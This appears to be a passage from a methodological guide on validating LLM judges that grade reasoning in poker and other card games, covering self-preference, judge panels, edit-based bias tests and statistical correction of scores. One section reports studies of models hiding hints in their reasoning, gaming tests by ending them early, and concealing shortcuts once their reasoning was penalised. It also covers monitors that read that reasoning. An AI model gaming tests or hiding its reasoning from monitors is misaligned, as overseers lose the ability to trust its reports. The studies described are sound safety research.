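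Those were paired comparisons. The best evidence on single grading comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Judges decided whether one output met one criterion, such as passing a particular software test, and a program supplied the right answer. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. That ratio makes the bias sound worse than it is, because GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall and very rarely passed failing code from unrelated models. Problem difficulty explains part of the ratio, which was between 7 and 15 among problems of similar difficulty. On simple formatting instructions, most judges showed little or no significant self-preference.

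Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference bias was much weaker in single grading than in paired comparisons. The bias was stronger for negative criteria, which deduct marks when the output meets them. A poker criterion such as "misstates the player's cards" is negative, so grades for factual accuracy may be more prone to self-preference than they seem.

Familiarity with the text is one possible reason judges favor models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave these models 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between predictability and this preference, so the cause isn't settled.

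Hiding the model's name is sensible but won't remove a judge's bias towards its own answers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. On a different task, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind grading. However, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

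#### Self-preference in the poker scores

In the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini graded its own traces. They later used GPT-5 to check the grades, but it regraded only ToolPoker's traces, so the check can't show whether GPT-4.1-mini favoured its own.

ToolPoker's own marks raise a related concern. ToolPoker is a Qwen model, but Dai and colleagues trained it on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, and both of its judges are also OpenAI models. A Claude or Gemini judge would have been a better check.

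To measure self-preference, researchers can keep the traces fixed and change the judge. They also have to allow for one judge being stricter than another:

self-preference = (own judge's score − outside judge's score, on the judge's own traces) − (own judge's score − outside judge's score, on unrelated models' traces)

In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini gave its own traces a factual score of 1.73 and the three Qwen players' traces 0.76 on average. Suppose a Claude judge gave the same traces 1.55 and 0.70. GPT-4.1-mini's scores would then be 0.18 points higher than Claude's for its own traces and 0.06 points higher for Qwen's, so its self-preference would be the difference, 0.12 points.

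Leaving out the second half of the formula can be misleading. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. The low scores may only mean that it is a strict judge. Dai and colleagues graded 20 traces per model, which is too few for this test. Ansari and colleagues calculate that detecting a fairly small bias (0.3 standard deviations) takes about 119 paired scores.

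A second test uses traces with known errors. The researcher can collect traces from several players, including the judge model itself, that all describe an unsuited hand as suited, and see whether the judge misses the error more often in its own traces.

### What a panel fixes

Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces the effect of any one judge's preferences. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference and gave the same or better accuracy, but some bias remained. *Poker Arena* goes further by excluding judges from the player's own family, although different players may then be graded by panels of different strictness.

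A panel doesn't fix errors that its members share. Researchers can estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides from the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 judge set-ups with an average error correlation of 0.36. The formula gives 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 effective judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. If poker judges had similar error correlations, three from different families would count as about 1.8 effective judges, and three from one family as about 1.5.

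Other studies found much the same. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. It also found that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge.

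Repeated votes from a single judge help little because the judge tends to repeat its errors. In the July 2026 audit, the errors of one Qwen3 judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 from vote to vote. Mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Switching to a newer or larger judge did not reliably help either. The audit compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only two of the 18 upgrades from one model to the next clearly helped, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest.

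Some apparent gains in accuracy may come from the software. In the audit's debate experiment, two judges discussed each verdict, and pairing a weak judge with a strong one raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. However, the program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening reply, and it didn't log how often this happened. A card-game study should count unreadable grades separately instead of giving them a default score.

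A researcher who uses a panel of judges to grade poker reasoning should calculate how the judges' errors correlate on traces with reference labels, then read every trace that all the judges got wrong.

### When the text comes from a model

A judge that works on human writing may fail on model writing. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, May 2026) tested judges on exam-style problems in German law, using 15 solutions each from people working alone, people working with AI, and models. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who wrote it, and the problem's creator also graded it.

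Nagl and colleagues then ran the single-expert version of the alternative annotator test, using the creator's grade as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, which was enough to pass, but none of them on model-written solutions.

Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tested did worse on model-written solutions, including judges from different companies. Fluency is more plausible, since they note that polished legal writing can hide a missing step in the argument and found many long model answers with shallow analysis. But each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 solutions, and the interval around the judge's 60% success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

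For card games, it is safest to validate the judge on traces from the kinds of model it will grade. Poker coaches' explanations or forum posts would be easier to collect, but good results on those might not carry over to model traces. If some models write long traces and others write two sentences, the test set should include enough of each to report results for each separately.

### Three errors to expect in card games

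The next three errors are hypotheses based on how judges behave on other tasks and on the poker writing in models' training data. No published experiment appears to have tested these hypotheses on a judge of card-game reasoning.

A judge may give credit for poker terms such as "range" and "GTO" even when the trace doesn't use them in a calculation. The heuristic-reasoning prompt that Dai and colleagues used encourages this, because it lists pot odds and Nash equilibrium as signs of principled reasoning but doesn't require the judge to check whether the player applied them correctly.

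One of their experiments, which trained ToolPoker without the reward for matching the solver's action, fits the hypothesis. This version scored 1.89 for heuristic reasoning, compared with 0.95 for the original Qwen model, but it played no better overall. It lost 58.5, 72 and 54.5 chips to three conventional programs, while the original lost 57.5, 73 and 68.5. The judge may have been rewarding vocabulary. But the model's factual score was only 1.08, so it may also have learned sound principles and applied them to wrong facts.

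Evidence from other fields is indirect. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicted the judge's preference correctly 63.7% of the time from how technical the responses were, but technical responses may often be better. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes model-written legal rulings that examiners praised for style and language, although the rulings' reasoning was often unfounded.

**Preferring popular advice to solver play.** Wang and colleagues point out that public writing about poker mostly explains memorable hands and ways to exploit weak players. Equilibrium play can look odd by comparison. For example, a player may check a strong hand but bet a weaker one because the weaker hand makes a better bluff. A judge that learned poker from public writing could mark down a trace that explains this correctly.

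To test for this bias, the researcher needs decisions where common advice loses a large share of the pot, say at least 10%, by the solver's values. The ten-nine hand would be a weak test because folding it loses less than 3%. For each decision, one trace argues for the popular action and another for the solver's. The two traces have similar length and vocabulary. The judge doesn't see the solver's values, and it should give the solver's side the higher score for strategic reasoning. Adding an equal number of hands where popular advice is right would show whether the judge simply favors unusual plays.

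**Treating a mixed strategy as indecision.** A judge might think a player who writes "I should bet here one time in three" is unable to decide. The closest evidence is inconclusive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that expressions of confidence or doubt affected every judge it tested, though stronger judges were less sensitive. In *JudgeProfile*, judges tended to prefer responses with more qualifications, which suggests that careful hedging could even raise a trace's score.

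The one-in-three bluff with a jack in Kuhn poker offers an exact test of whether the judge distinguishes a mixed strategy from indecision. One trace could read, "If I bluff more often than one time in three, a queen can call at a profit. My random number is 0.20, so this time I bet." Another could read, "Betting might work, but checking might be better. I'm not sure. I'll bet." Both traces lead to a bet, but only the first gives a reason for mixing. The first should score 2 for strategic reasoning and the second 0. If they get similar scores, the judge isn't making the distinction.

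### A set of paired traces

These tests all change one feature of a trace and compare the scores before and after, a method software testers call metamorphic testing. It works without an expert grade for every trace, because the researcher only needs to know how the score should change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) edits layout or wording, which should not affect the score, and also edits substance, which should. A good test needs both kinds of edit, because a judge that gave every trace a 2 would pass all the tests of the first kind and fail all those of the second.

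The right change in score also depends on the criterion. In an example from *SANE* (2026), adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

The following trace was written for this reference. Suppose an equity calculator confirms the 40%, so the trace deserves 2 on all three criteria:

> The opponent is all in, so I can only call or fold. The pot is 10 chips and a call costs 5, so I need 5/15, or 33%, equity. I have 40% against the opponent's likely range, so I call.

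The table shows how each edit should change the scores. For factual accuracy, it uses the levels from the earlier sample prompt, where a harmless false claim scores 1 and one that could change the decision scores 0.

| Edit | Factual accuracy | Strategic reasoning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content in jargon: "Villain jams. I need 33% and have 40% against his range, so calling is +EV." | No change | No change | No change |
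| Jargon replaces the calculation: "This is a standard GTO call against villain's range. I call." | Becomes "no score" | Falls from 2 to 0 | No change |
| Four true but irrelevant sentences added | No change | No change | No change |
| Equity changed from 40% to 60% | Falls from 2 to 1 | No change | No change |
| Equity changed from 40% to 20%, and both the conclusion and the action changed to a fold | Falls from 2 to 0 | No change | No change |
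| Action changed to a fold, with the text left alone | No change | No change | Falls from 2 to 0 |

The strategic-reasoning column is meant for a rubric that scores factual errors separately. If the rubric doesn't, the researcher has to decide beforehand how much a wrong number should lower the score.

Changing a number takes care because other parts of the trace may depend on it. If the 20% edit had left "I call" in place, the trace would have become inconsistent as well as inaccurate, and either fault could have lowered the score. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) deals with this by rewriting every passage that states or implies the changed value, then checking that the correct answer is different. A second person should do the same check on poker pairs.

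The researcher should also repeat the first and third edits on traces that deserve a 0 or a 1, such as "Calling is cheap and my hand looks decent, so I call." The score should still stay the same. A trace that already scores 2 can't go any higher, so a judge biased toward jargon or length would appear unbiased if tested only on those traces.

The pairs of original and edited traces should come from many different hands, since a judge may react to something peculiar about a single hand. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.5 from pair to pair, 100 pairs from different hands will measure the average change to within about 0.1 points. Grading some unedited traces twice shows how much the scores vary without any edit.

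Making the edits by hand or with fixed templates is safest. If another model rewrites the traces, it may change their style, and a judge from the same model family could respond to the change in style instead of the intended edit.

When a judge fails one of these tests, the rubric may be the cause. If adding jargon raises the score, for example, the researcher could revise the rubric so that a term earns credit only when the player uses it to reach a conclusion. The researcher should then test the revised rubric on new pairs.

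## Whether a high score means better reasoning

A judge can agree with experts and pass every bias test, yet still give scores that have little to do with how a model decides. The experts and the judge read the same written reasoning, and a model can write a persuasive case for an action it chose for other reasons. To find out whether the written reasoning matters, researchers can compare scores with game results, measure how scores change with training, and test whether changing the written reasons changes the model's action.

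### Scores and results

In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips over the 50 sessions, more than four times as many as Grok 4, which came second. But Claude ranked fifth of the seven models by average score on the nine axes, where Grok came first. The rank correlation between average score and chips won was 0.57 (p = 0.18). *Poker Arena* concludes that ranking models by a single number, such as chips won, gives a wrong picture of their abilities.

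Seven models are too few to support that conclusion or the opposite one. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data are consistent with either no link or a very strong one. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude, and the correlation among the other six models is 0.94. That doesn't justify leaving Claude out, because its win is about three standard errors above zero and is one of the firmer results in the tournament. Third to sixth place are much less certain, because those four models finished within 1,850 chips of each other and each total has a standard error of more than 2,600.

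The average is also a poor test of a judge, since judges supply only about 8% of it. Some of the rest measures results directly. Successful bluffs make up 40% of the bluffing score, and the adaptability score gives more credit to strategy changes that were followed by higher profits. Part of any correlation between the average and chips therefore comes from how the scores are calculated.

Liang and colleagues report stronger correlations in Hanabi. Game score had a correlation of 0.76 with first-order scores (how well the receiver understood the hint-giver) and 0.58 with second-order scores (how well the hint-giver predicted the receiver). Recalculating both figures from the published averages of the 14 models gives the same values, so the sample is 14 models rather than the hundreds of games they played. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 0.39 to 0.92 for first-order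 scores and 0.07 to 0.85 for second-order scores.

The difference between the two correlations is too uncertain to support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that interpreting a partner matters more for success than predicting how the partner will interpret you. A standard test for correlations measured on the same models gives p ≈ 0.11.

The published game scores are almost certainly percentages, although the paper gives the maximum as 25. DeepSeek-R1 averages 30, every published minimum and maximum is a multiple of four, and the table's caption mentions a 100-point scale. On that reading, DeepSeek-R1, the best player, averaged 7.5 points out of 25. Six models averaged less than 2 points and the other eight between 4.9 and 7.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between very poor players and poor ones. Among the eight better models, the first-order correlation is 0.60, and it falls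 to 0.25 without Qwen3-30B.

A model's reasoning scores can be a poor guide to how well it plays. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B had nearly equal first-order scores (81.7 and 82.3), and Llama had a higher second-order score (69.8 against 60.7). Yet Llama averaged 1.8 points per game and Qwen averaged 5.7.

Even a strong correlation between the judge's score and the game score wouldn't prove that the judge's score measures the reasoning behind good play, because general ability could raise both. A model that reads long prompts carefully will probably misplay fewer cards and also write clearer statements. If general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with the game score and 0.85 with the judge's score, and nothing else connected the two scores, they would still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77, about what Liang and colleagues found.

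Dai and colleagues trained the model ToolPoker to consult a solver, and the solver is clearly a common cause of the model's high grades and strong play. In Leduc, ToolPoker scored 1.96 for heuristic reasoning, 1.95 for factual alignment and 1.91 for consistency, and it lost only 3 chips in 100 hands to CFR+, a program that approximates equilibrium play. The solver supplies both the recommended action and the figures quoted in ToolPoker's trace, so it could improve the play and the grades even if the written reasoning contributed nothing.

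A weak correlation also doesn't refute a reasoning score, because noise in either measure makes a real link look weaker. If the true correlation were 0.8 and half the variation in the measured scores were noise, the expected measured correlation would be 0.8 × √0.5 ≈ 0.57. That much noise is plausible in *Poker Arena*, where the seven models' intervals all overlap. A model can also reason well and still win few chips because of luck or the choice of opponents.

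Comparing traces from the same model on the same decision would be more informative, because neither general ability nor the difficulty of the hand could explain a difference in results. A researcher could give a model one decision 20 times at a temperature above 0, have a judge grade each trace without seeing the action, and check whether traces with higher grades lead to a smaller value loss. The researcher would have to cut any sentence that names the action and choose decisions on which the model sometimes makes a mistake that loses a lot of value. None of the three card-game studies reports a test like this.

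### What training does to the score

Before building ToolPoker, Dai and colleagues tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B to reason well without a solver. In the first stage, the model imitated about 5,000 worked examples. CFR+ chose each action, other programs supplied figures such as the probability of winning, and GPT-5-mini wrote the matching reasoning. The researchers used the same three criteria to filter out weak examples and, later, to grade the model. In the second stage, the model learned from rewards based either on its results against copies of itself or on CFR+'s assessment of each action.

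The table shows the Leduc results. The last column gives the average number of chips won or lost per 100 hands against the seven opponents that all four versions faced.

| Training | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency | Chips against CFR+ | Average chips, seven opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| CFR+ rewards only | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −55.0 | −28.7 |
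| Imitation, then self-play rewards | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 | −80.5 |
| Imitation, then CFR+ rewards | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 | −15.3 |

Heuristic-reasoning scores correlate almost perfectly with whether a model was trained to imitate the examples. The two versions that were scored about 1.9, and the two that weren't scored about 0.95. How well the models play depends instead on the rewards used in training. The model trained only on CFR+ rewards played better than the original against all seven opponents, though its heuristic-reasoning score didn't improve. The model trained on imitation and then self-play doubled the original's score but played worse than the original against all seven.

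Dai and colleagues write that CFR+ rewards alone brought no improvement in Leduc, and cite a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini. Their table lists that loss under the self-play version, and shows that the model trained only on CFR+ rewards beat GPT-4.1-mini by 2.5 chips.

The differences in play are less certain than the differences in heuristic reasoning. If the result of a single Leduc hand has a standard deviation of 4 chips, each seven-opponent average has a standard error of about 15, and the gap between −47.9 and −80.5 is about one and a half times its standard error. The results don't establish that imitation made the model play worse, but they do show that the heuristic-reasoning score can double without any visible improvement in play.

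Heuristic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but factual alignment rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. One explanation is that the model learned the style of professional reasoning. The training examples mention equity, pot odds and ranges in the right places, with figures that programs had calculated. After training, the model had to produce these figures without the programs, and it could copy the form of the argument much more easily than the arithmetic. With 20 traces per model, the gain in factual alignment could easily be noise.

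Reasoning that names a principle without applying it is harder to detect when researchers use the same criteria to filter training examples and to grade the trained model. Suppose half the candidate examples apply a principle correctly and half only name it, and the judge gives full marks to 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. If the researchers keep only examples with full marks, 40% of the remaining examples (0.30/0.75) will still only name the principle. A model that learns to imitate them will pick up the same fault, and the judge will tend to miss it again in the model's traces.

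Dai and colleagues partly share this reading. They say that training helped the model imitate professional styles of reasoning, but that it still struggled to derive equity and ranges precisely. They also say that its strategic reasoning improved and its actions matched its reasoning more closely. Their descriptions of a related model, a version of ToolPoker trained on examples but without the reward stage, are harder to reconcile. In the main text, they write that it "imitates reasoning superficially". In an appendix, they take its results as a sign that ToolPoker "internalizes core strategic structures" and needs the solver mainly for exact numbers.

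A different judge, such as Claude or Gemini, could regrade the traces under the stricter rubric suggested earlier, which gives no credit for jargon that the reasoning doesn't use. If the gain of 0.98 shrank to 0.2, most of it would have come from the original judge and rubric. If the gain stayed near 0.98, all the judges might still be overrating professional vocabulary, so a poker expert should also grade a sample, including some traces rewritten in plain words. The expert could establish whether the model applies the principles correctly, but not whether they affect its play.

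To test that, a researcher could give both the original model and the trained one the correct equity and price of a call in the prompt, but not the solver's action. If the trained model has learned a useful way of thinking and lacks only the numbers, it should improve more than the original. If it has learned only how such reasoning sounds, both models should improve by about the same amount.

Training can also improve a model's play while making its reasoning less accurate, so better moves don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In their chess experiments, Kim and colleagues taught two models to write a win rate for each move they considered, then rewarded them only for choosing good moves. Qwen3-8B's share of best moves rose from 21% to 53%, but its average error in estimating win rates rose from 31 to 45 percentage points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's share of best moves rose from 22% to 54%,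 while its error rose from 35 to 73 points.

The moves also stopped following from the analysis. Before the reward stage, in 98% of positions, R1-Distill chose the move with the highest win rate in its own trace. Afterwards it did so in only 31%, so something other than the printed win rates must have determined most of its moves.

### Whether the trace shows how the model chose

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. The consistency grade measures whether the text supports the action, not whether the trace is faithful. A model can choose an action for a reason it never mentions and then write an argument consistent with that action.

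Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested faithfulness by slipping hints about the answer into questions. If a model switches its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched, its trace acknowledged the hint only about one time in four. A consistency judge could still have given the other traces full marks if they argued for the answer the model gave.

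Incomplete traces can still contain useful information. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes ended software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating.

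Google found a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

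If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Its reasoning would have looked more honest while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model and didn't involve card games.

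Training a card player on a judge's grades can raise the grades without improving the player's reasoning. If the player loses reward whenever the judge finds a false claim about equity, it can avoid the penalty by estimating equity better or by no longer stating it. If it loses reward for inconsistency, it can decide first and then write whatever supports the decision. Of these changes, only better estimates would improve the reasoning. Filtering examples with a judge, as Dai and colleagues did, carries a milder form of the same risk, because it also selects text for how it looks to the judge.

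Newer models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A judge can learn less from the trace when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

Poker researchers could adapt the hint test. They could give a model the same decision with and without an irrelevant note, such as "the last player in this seat folded", and check whether the note appears in the trace when the action changes. A model's choice of action also varies at random, so the researchers would need to repeat the original prompt to see how often the action changes without the note.

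Editing the trace tests the stated reasons more directly. In the earlier example, the player needs 33% equity to call an all-in bet, estimates 40% and calls. A researcher can stop the trace after the estimate, change 40% to 20% and let the model continue. If the model folds, the estimate was influencing the decision. If it accepts the new figure and still calls, the estimate probably had no effect. Cases where the model corrects the figure should be analyzed separately, since it may be recalculating from the cards.

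### Grading the trace as an explanation

A researcher can reply that a trace graded only as an explanation doesn't need to have caused the action. A poker coach can explain a solver's bluff well without having helped choose it. Similarly, GPT-5-mini wrote reasoning for actions that CFR+ had already chosen. A grader can check whether such an explanation gets the cards right, calculates the pot odds correctly and gives good reasons for the action, none of which depends on what caused the action.

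The reply is sound, but it supports only claims about the text. The table applies only if experts have validated the judge on the relevant criterion.

| Claim | Is the judge's score enough? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trace describes the cards and odds accurately | Yes | None |
| The trace gives a good argument for its action | Yes | None |
| The trace would help someone learn poker | No | A test of whether readers improve |
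| The model can work out pot odds | Only partly | Correct answers on new hands, with no pot odds in the prompt |
| The model acted for the reasons it gave | No | Tests that change the reasons and observe the action |
| Better reasoning made the model play better | No | Repeated decisions by the same model, plus tests that change the reasons |

The claim about pot odds is only partly supported. A correct figure in a trace is some evidence that the model can calculate pot odds, even if it didn't use the figure when choosing its action. But the model may have copied it from the prompt, as it could in *Poker Arena*.

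The score should be labeled "quality of written explanation", because that is what the judge graded. Calling it "strategic reasoning" suggests something about how the model decides. Dai and colleagues could fairly say that their model learned through imitation to write explanations that GPT-4.1-mini rated as much more principled. They would need the further tests to say that it reasons more strategically.

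Treating the trace as an explanation also doesn't justify concluding that a factor missing from it had no effect. If a judge finds no sign that a player was swayed by an opponent's reputation or a note in the prompt, the player may still have been swayed without writing it down.

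## Correcting scores and comparing models

Even a claim about only the written explanation depends on how often the judge is wrong. Researchers can use the judge's two error rates to estimate the scores an expert would have given, provided those rates hold for the traces being graded.

### Undoing the judge's errors

The judge in the earlier 100-trace example passes 95% of sound traces and 60% of faulty ones. Suppose it grades 1,000 new traces from each of two models, and passes 88% of Model A's and 81% of Model B's. If t is the true pass rate, meaning the share of traces an expert would pass, then

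observed rate = 0.95 × t + 0.60 × (1 − t) = 0.60 + 0.35 × t

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60)

Model A's true pass rate is therefore 0.28/0.35 = 80%, and Model B's is 0.21/0.35 = 60%. The judge's scores differ by only 7 points, rather than the true 20, because the judge passes 60% of faulty traces.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The paper also shows that a single judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. This judge's raw score is too high for models with a true pass rate below about 92% and too low for models above that.

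The correction also works for a 0-to-2 scale, but the researcher has to estimate how often the grader gives each grade to traces with each true score. This requires enough labelled traces at every true score, and some scores may be rare.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The 60% figure came from only 20 faulty traces, and its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Model A's corrected rate would be 88% if the judge passes 39% of faulty traces, and 59% if it passes 78%.

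Lee and colleagues combine all the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₂] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n graded traces, and t is the corrected rate. The judge passes a share f of the m₁ traces that experts labelled faulty and a share s of the m₂ traces they labelled sound. For Model A, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 63% to 97%. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would be 74% to 86%. Grading more traces with the judge can't narrow the interval beyond a limit set by the labelled sample.

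Most of the loss of precision comes from dividing by (s − f)². For this judge, s − f is only 0.35, so the correction nearly triples any error in the observed rate.

The 100 expert labels may be more useful on their own. If they came from a random sample of Model A's traces, they give an estimate of 80% with a standard error of 4 points, less than half that of the corrected score. Under the formula in Lee and colleagues, even an unlimited number of judge grades gives a better estimate than the expert labels alone only if the judge is fairly accurate. When half the traces are sound and the judge is equally good at recognising both kinds, it must be about 85% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on people's votes between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

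The correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier set of traces with a different share of faults. Those labels can't be used to estimate the new pass rate directly, but the judge's error rates may still apply to the new traces.

### When the correction fails

A labelled sample can contain a higher proportion of faulty traces than the graded set without causing bias, as long as the faulty traces are of the same kind. The balanced test set proposed earlier may break this condition, because it deliberately includes traces that sound expert but are wrong. Suppose the judge passes 80% of those and 60% of ordinary faulty traces. Using the 80% figure would put Model A's corrected pass rate at (0.88 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80) = 53%, instead of the 80% obtained with the 60% figure. Researchers should therefore estimate the error rates from a random sample and report the difficult traces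 separately.

Comparisons between models also fail if the judge treats the models differently. For example, suppose the judge is more lenient towards fluent writing, and one of two models writes much more fluently:

| | Plain writer | Fluent writer |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 60% |
| Judge passes sound traces | 95% | 95% |
| Judge passes faulty traces | 60% | 80% |
| Observed pass rate | 84.5% | 89% |
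| Corrected with the plain writer's error rates | 70% | 83% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

The fluent writer is 10 points worse than the plain writer but appears 4.5 points better. Applying the plain writer's error rates to both models increases the fluent writer's false lead to 13 points. A shared correction cannot fix a reversed ranking because it divides the observed gap by a positive number, which leaves the same model ahead, so each model needs its own labelled sample.

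Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer, much as a poker judge might grade a trace without seeing the action. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

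The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of the rejected answers may have been rejected fairly, because Fiedler labeled answers as correct if they matched the answer key, and a model can reach the right answer by poor reasoning.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can mislead even when no difference in those rates has been found. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's overall quality between the two models included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the models were almost tied.

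If researchers know what causes the difference, they may be able to adjust for it. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's scores, and then combining the results.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge scores with a few expert labels, without estimating separate error rates. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled traces and subtracts that error from the judge's average score on the unlabelled traces.

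Suppose a model has written 500 traces, which the judge scores from 0 to 2:

1. The researcher picks 50 traces at random, and an expert grades them without seeing the judge's scores.
2. On those 50, the judge averages 1.54 and the expert 1.30, so the judge is 0.24 points too generous.
3. On the other 450, the judge averages 1.50.
4. The corrected average is 1.50 − 0.24 = 1.26.

The uncertainty comes from both groups:

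standard error = √(variance of judge scores/450 + variance of (judge − expert)/50)

If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the judge's scores and 0.4 for the differences between judge and expert, the standard error is 0.061. With the expert's 50 grades alone, which have a standard deviation of 0.6, it would be 0.085. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 96 expert grades.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

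estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled traces − judge's average on labelled traces)

In the example, this is 1.30 + λ × (1.50 − 1.54). The judge's scores suggest that the expert happened to receive slightly better traces than average, so the estimate moves down. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier 1.26, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. A λ of about 0.8 minimises the variance here.

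*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction when both use the same random labelled sample. The next table applies the paper's formulas to Model A, with 100 expert labels and 1,000 traces that only the judge has graded. The last column is for a better judge that passes only 10% of faulty traces.

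| Method | Standard error, judge passes 60% of faulty traces | Standard error, judge passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 8.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 points | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |

The weaker judge adds almost nothing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert labels the combined data are worth:

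effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels/total traces))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores. With the weaker judge (r² = 0.19), 100 expert labels are as informative as about 120 would be without a judge, and with the better judge (r² = 0.67), they are as informative as about 258. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. He also recommends labelling at least 30 items for each model or condition, with 15 as the minimum.

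The labelled traces must be a random sample, because the method assumes that the judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled traces. If half the labelled traces were faulty, compared with 20% of Model A's output, the weaker judge's pass rate on them would be 27.5 percentage points higher than the expert's. Subtracting that from the judge's 88% pass rate for Model A would give 60.5% instead of the correct 80%. The main advantage of the error-rate correction is that it would still give 80%.

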